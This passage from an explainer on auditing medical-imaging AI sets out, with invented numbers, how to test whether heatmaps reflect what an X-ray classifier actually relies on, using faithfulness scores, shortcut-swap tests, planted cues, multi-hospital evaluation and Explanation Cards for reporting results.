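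Suppose that the copies score as follows on X-rays edited so that the marker appears at random:

| Marks used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Radiologists' outlines | 68.5% |
| Random | 68% |
| Inverted | 68% |

If repeated training runs differ by about a point, there is no sign that the radiologists' knowledge contributed to the gain.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that future research use a tougher control, training models to highlight deliberately implausible regions. If a copy of a model could learn to highlight the shoulders while giving the same answers as before, the heatmap's position would reveal little about the evidence behind those answers.

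These controls can rule out the human marks as the reason for an improvement, but they can't show what the version on sale relies on because they only test the training procedure.

### Scoring faithfulness

Four common scores test whether a heatmap highlights what the model's answer depends on. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer for the complete image. A tester ranks the $n$ regions of the image by attribution. Let $x^{-k}$ be the image without the top $k$ regions, and $x^{+k}$ an image with only those regions. Sufficiency, as before, is $p(x) - p(x^{+k})$, and comprehensiveness is $p(x) - p(x^{-k})$. The deletion and insertion scores average the confidence over all the steps:

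$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(x^{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(x^{+k})$$

A faithful heatmap should have low sufficiency and deletion scores, and high comprehensiveness and insertion scores. If a company fills the removed regions in the same way throughout, reporting all four scores amounts to only two different tests, because the average comprehensiveness over all values of $k$ is $p(x)$ minus the deletion score, and the average sufficiency is $p(x)$ minus the insertion score.

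Suppose that the software is 95% confident that a heart is enlarged, and that a tester divides the X-ray into the heart, chest wall, lungs and corner. Assume for now that removing a region only hides it and has no other effect. The table compares the company's heatmap with one that ranks the corner first:

| Order of regions | Confidence as regions are removed | Deletion | Confidence as regions are added | Insertion |
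|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, chest wall, lungs, corner | 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Corner, heart, chest wall, lungs | 0.62, 0.57, 0.53, 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.91 |

The heatmap that ranks the corner first is more faithful on both scores. Good scores can rule out a heatmap that omits most of what the answer depends on, but they can't show that the model relied on good evidence, because a heatmap that correctly highlights the marker would also score well.

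### Why masked inputs can mislead

In practice, the tester has to fill the removed regions with something, and the model may react to the filling. These are invented scores for the same X-ray, treating the heart and chest wall as the highlighted region:

| Filling | Confidence with only this region | Sufficiency | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal removal, as assumed above | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
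| Grey | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Blur | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

When everything except the heart and chest wall is blurred, the marker is still visible as a bright smudge, so the model stays confident. Filling the heart with grey creates an image unlike any in training, which is why the model loses confidence. A company could report sufficiency with blur and comprehensiveness with grey, and both scores would look excellent. The choice of replacement doesn't always matter so much. Dembinsky and colleagues reached similar conclusions whether they replaced pixels with an average value or added noise to them.

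In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) separate two conditions that a faithful attribution has to meet. They work for Guide Labs, which builds language models designed to be interpretable, and the paper presents the company's own model.

**Agreement** means that the attribution predicts what happens when someone changes the input. If $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change in the model's raw score, $\Delta$ is the observed change and $\xi$ is the tolerance, then

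$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

In the example, removing the corner lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.62, a drop of about 2.5 in the raw score. If the gradient heatmap implied a drop of 0.1, its error would be 2.4, and it would fail at a tolerance of 0.5.

**Validity** means that training prepared the model for the altered inputs used in the test. The Guide Labs model learned to reconstruct text with some words replaced by a special symbol, so a missing word is a familiar input. An ordinary X-ray classifier isn't trained on images with parts removed, so its response when the heart is greyed out may not reflect how much it normally relies on the heart.

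The VisFIS experiments show how large this effect can be. Hiding random objects during training raised accuracy by 25 points when only the marked objects were visible, but accuracy on complete, familiar images hardly changed, from 71.4% to 71.7%. Someone who tested only the network trained without hidden objects might have concluded that it couldn't use the marked objects, when much of its difficulty may have come from the masking.

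Even if a model is trained with masks that leave small, scattered holes, one large hole may still be unfamiliar to it. The hole's shape can also reveal the answer, since a hole shaped like an enlarged heart shows that the heart is enlarged. Dembinsky and colleagues avoided a similar problem in training by covering each garment with a circle instead of cutting out its outline. For X-rays, a tester could cover the same large rectangle in every patient's image.

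### The MARS criteria

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose four criteria, abbreviated as MARS. They use the example of a picture of a cat next to a litter box, which a model labels "cat":

- **Meaningful**: the explanation highlights the cat and ignores the litter box.
- **Aligned**: the model builds its prediction directly from the explanation.
- **Robust**: the explanation stays the same when the litter box disappears.
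- **Sufficient**: the highlighted part alone is enough to recover the prediction.

When human marks define what is relevant, the first criterion is the match under another name. "Aligned" has nothing to do with an alignment loss here. It describes how a model works, and an ordinary classifier with a heatmap added afterwards doesn't qualify. Lobet and Chiaromonte build networks that do, by giving each part $z_i$ of the input a coefficient $\pi_i(x)$ and adding up the results:

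$$\hat y = a + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, z_i$$

The coefficients are the explanation, and the prediction follows from them by simple arithmetic. But a network computes the coefficients from the whole image, so a hospital's marker in the image could cause it to assign large coefficients to the heart. The explanation would then be meaningful and aligned, even though the marker had determined the prediction. The robustness criterion should expose this, because removing the marker would change the coefficients.

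Alignment doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. One of their networks classified artificial images of shapes accurately, but its explanations identified the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Redesigning the part that produces the coefficients largely fixed this.

Agreement and validity are conditions for trusting a test, whereas MARS describes what makes an explanation good. Lobet and Chiaromonte test sufficiency and robustness by filtering an image with its own explanation and running the model again on the result. The filtered image is a masked input, so the validity condition applies to their test too.

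### Testing reliance directly

Testers can also check, without using the heatmap, how the model answers when it sees only the expert's region or only the suspected shortcut. Suppose the invented software gets 62% right when it sees only the heart and chest wall, and when it sees only the corner, it gives the answer usually associated with the marker's presence or absence 90% of the time. On the measure used by Dembinsky and colleagues, the difference is $62 - 90 = -28$ percentage points, so the software depends more on the corner.

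The company could fairly object that its software was never trained on such images. A better test keeps the X-ray complete and swaps only the corner. The software was trained on corners both with and without the marker, although some combinations of corner and heart were rare.

| Change to the X-ray | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the marker, enlarged hearts | 441 of 450 | 182 of 450 |
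| Add the marker, normal hearts | 432 of 450 | 178 of 450 |

The tester also swaps one unmarked corner for another to see whether pasting itself changes the answers. This changes 1% of them. Swapping the marker changes more than half, which is above the 2% limit set in advance. The software therefore fails the reliance test, although it passed the match test with four attribution methods.

If few answers had changed, the test would have ruled out heavy reliance on this marker but not on anything else. A high score on the expert's region alone would not have ruled out heavy reliance on the marker, since a model may use the heart only when there is no marker. Pacemaker wires lie inside the region, so they need a different approach. A tester could collect X-rays of people who have a pacemaker and a normal heart.

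### Planting a known shortcut

Testers can estimate how often the match test misses a shortcut by planting one in new copies of the model. They add a cue to the training images, train the copies, and swap the cue to confirm that the copies rely on it. The fraction of copies that still pass the match test is an estimate of $q$, the share of models with shortcuts that produce a match.

If the company trains 20 copies that rely on a small triangle in the corner, and 16 of them pass with input gradients, then $q = 0.8$. Under the earlier assumptions, where every sound model matches and the observer starts at 50%, a match raises confidence to $1/(1+0.8)$, or 56%. With only 20 copies, $q$ could plausibly be between 0.58 and 0.92, which would put confidence between 52% and 63%. If only 5 copies passed a stricter test that used occlusion and limited the attribution outside the outline, $q$ would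 be 0.25 and a match would raise confidence to 80%.

The estimate applies only to shortcuts like the planted one. Results for a triangle may not carry over to a scanner that slightly darkens the whole image, and no training objective reliably dealt with the similar colour cast described earlier. Testers can plant several kinds of cue, but only kinds that someone has already thought of.

### Testing at new hospitals

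Data from new hospitals can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because the cues there may differ in ways the testers didn't plan. The results depend on which hospitals take part. Suppose that the software performs at three new hospitals as it did in the original table, and that 10% of patients at each have an enlarged heart:

| Use of the marker | Enlarged hearts found | Normal hearts recognised | Overall accuracy |
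|---|---|---|---|
| On no X-rays | 40% | 96% | 90.4% |
| On every X-ray | 98% | 40% | 45.8% |
| Mostly on sicker patients, as in training | 92.2% | 90.4% | 90.6% |

At the hospital without markers, the software misses 60% of patients with enlarged hearts, yet its overall accuracy is almost the same as at the hospital that follows the training pattern. Testers therefore need to report results for sick and healthy patients separately. Testing at the third hospital wouldn't reveal the shortcut, because the marker still predicts the diagnosis there.

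Good results at varied hospitals can rule out a serious drop in performance under the conditions tested. Poor results show that there is a problem but don't identify its cause, which could be a marker, a different scanner or different patients. Swapping the marker would help to find the cause.

### Can the other tests predict performance elsewhere?

Data from new hospitals is expensive, so it would help if tests on familiar data could predict how a model will perform there. Ying and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with about 100 versions of UpDn trained on CLEVR-XAI. They used measurements on familiar questions to predict accuracy on the shifted questions. They repeatedly fitted the prediction to 90 models and tested it on the other ten. Their "right-reason" scores measured accuracy from the marked objects, stability when unmarked objects changed, and confidence when only unmarked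 objects remained.

| Measurements on familiar questions | Correlation with shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy from the marked objects | 0.333 |
| Stability when unmarked objects changed | 0.157 |
| Confidence from unmarked objects | 0.021 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.863 |
| Ordinary accuracy and all right-reason scores | 0.852 |
| Ordinary accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 |
| Ordinary accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

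Adding the right-reason scores to ordinary accuracy didn't predict the results any better than accuracy alone. Average confidence helped a little, but not for LXMERT, the other network. Ying and colleagues still consider the right-reason scores sensible goals for a model, but don't recommend using them to measure how well it will generalise.

This is a serious objection to using reliance tests in place of new data, but a less serious one to using them to find a particular fault. The models all had the same architecture and faced the same kind of shift, so those that did better on familiar questions tended to do better on shifted ones too. The right-reason scores also measured general tendencies, not dependence on one known cue. In the invented case, swapping the marker predicts the failures at new hospitals, while the 91.3% accuracy on familiar data does not, but the example can't show how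 often that happens in practice.

### Who could run the tests

Some of these tests need only the ability to submit images and receive scores, while others need the training data.

| Test | Access needed | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Training code, settings and records | The company, with an assessor checking |
| Match with occlusion or SHAP | Images in, scores out; expert marks | A hospital, researcher or assessor |
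| Match with gradients or Grad-CAM | The model's internal workings | The company, or an assessor it admits |
| Random or inverted marks | Training data, code and computing power | The company, or an assessor with full access |
| Faithfulness scores | Images in, scores out; the heatmaps | A hospital, researcher or assessor |
| Swapping a suspected shortcut | Images in, answers out | A hospital, researcher or assessor |
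| Planted shortcuts | Training data, code and computing power | The company, or an assessor with full access |
| New hospitals | The software and reliably labelled X-rays | Hospitals that supplied no training data |

The tests that need no inside access can still take many runs. With 20 steps for deletion and 20 for insertion, each image takes 40 runs, so 1,000 X-rays take 40,000, and a second type of filling doubles that. The software also has to accept edited images. If it returns only a diagnosis and no score, a tester can still count how many answers change. Outsiders will find it harder to work out which shortcut to test, because the link between the marker and the diagnosis is visible in the training data, and perhaps only the company has that data.

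An assessor with full access still needs to test the version hospitals use. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which models with indistinguishable accuracy had contradictory explanations for the same input. Testing a retrained copy is therefore not enough to certify the product, and the product needs new tests after an update.

### Reporting the results on an Explanation Card

Users need to know what the tests found, and they could learn this from the Explanation Cards that Günther and colleagues propose. One example card is for a loan applicant whom a bank has advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, saving any larger amount would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job could change the decision.

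In another example, a doctor sees SHAP scores from a model that predicts heart disease. The provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age in the model, and plots the range of changes in the prediction. If the range is wide, the card shows that the doctor can't tell from the SHAP scores how age affects the prediction.

Günther and colleagues designed the cards for tables of data, not images, and have yet to test whether they prevent misunderstandings. They say that each explanation method and use needs its own card. A card for the invented software might read:

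> The coloured area shows where small changes to the image would most affect the score. We trained the software to highlight the heart, so a highlighted heart is not evidence that the diagnosis is right. Removing a marker from the corner of the X-ray changed more than half of the results for patients with enlarged hearts. A normal result is not reliable if your hospital does not use this marker.

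A company with these results should fix the software before selling it. If the company had never tested the marker, it could truthfully report an 84% match on its card without mentioning the fault. An independent assessor should therefore help decide which tests a card must cover.
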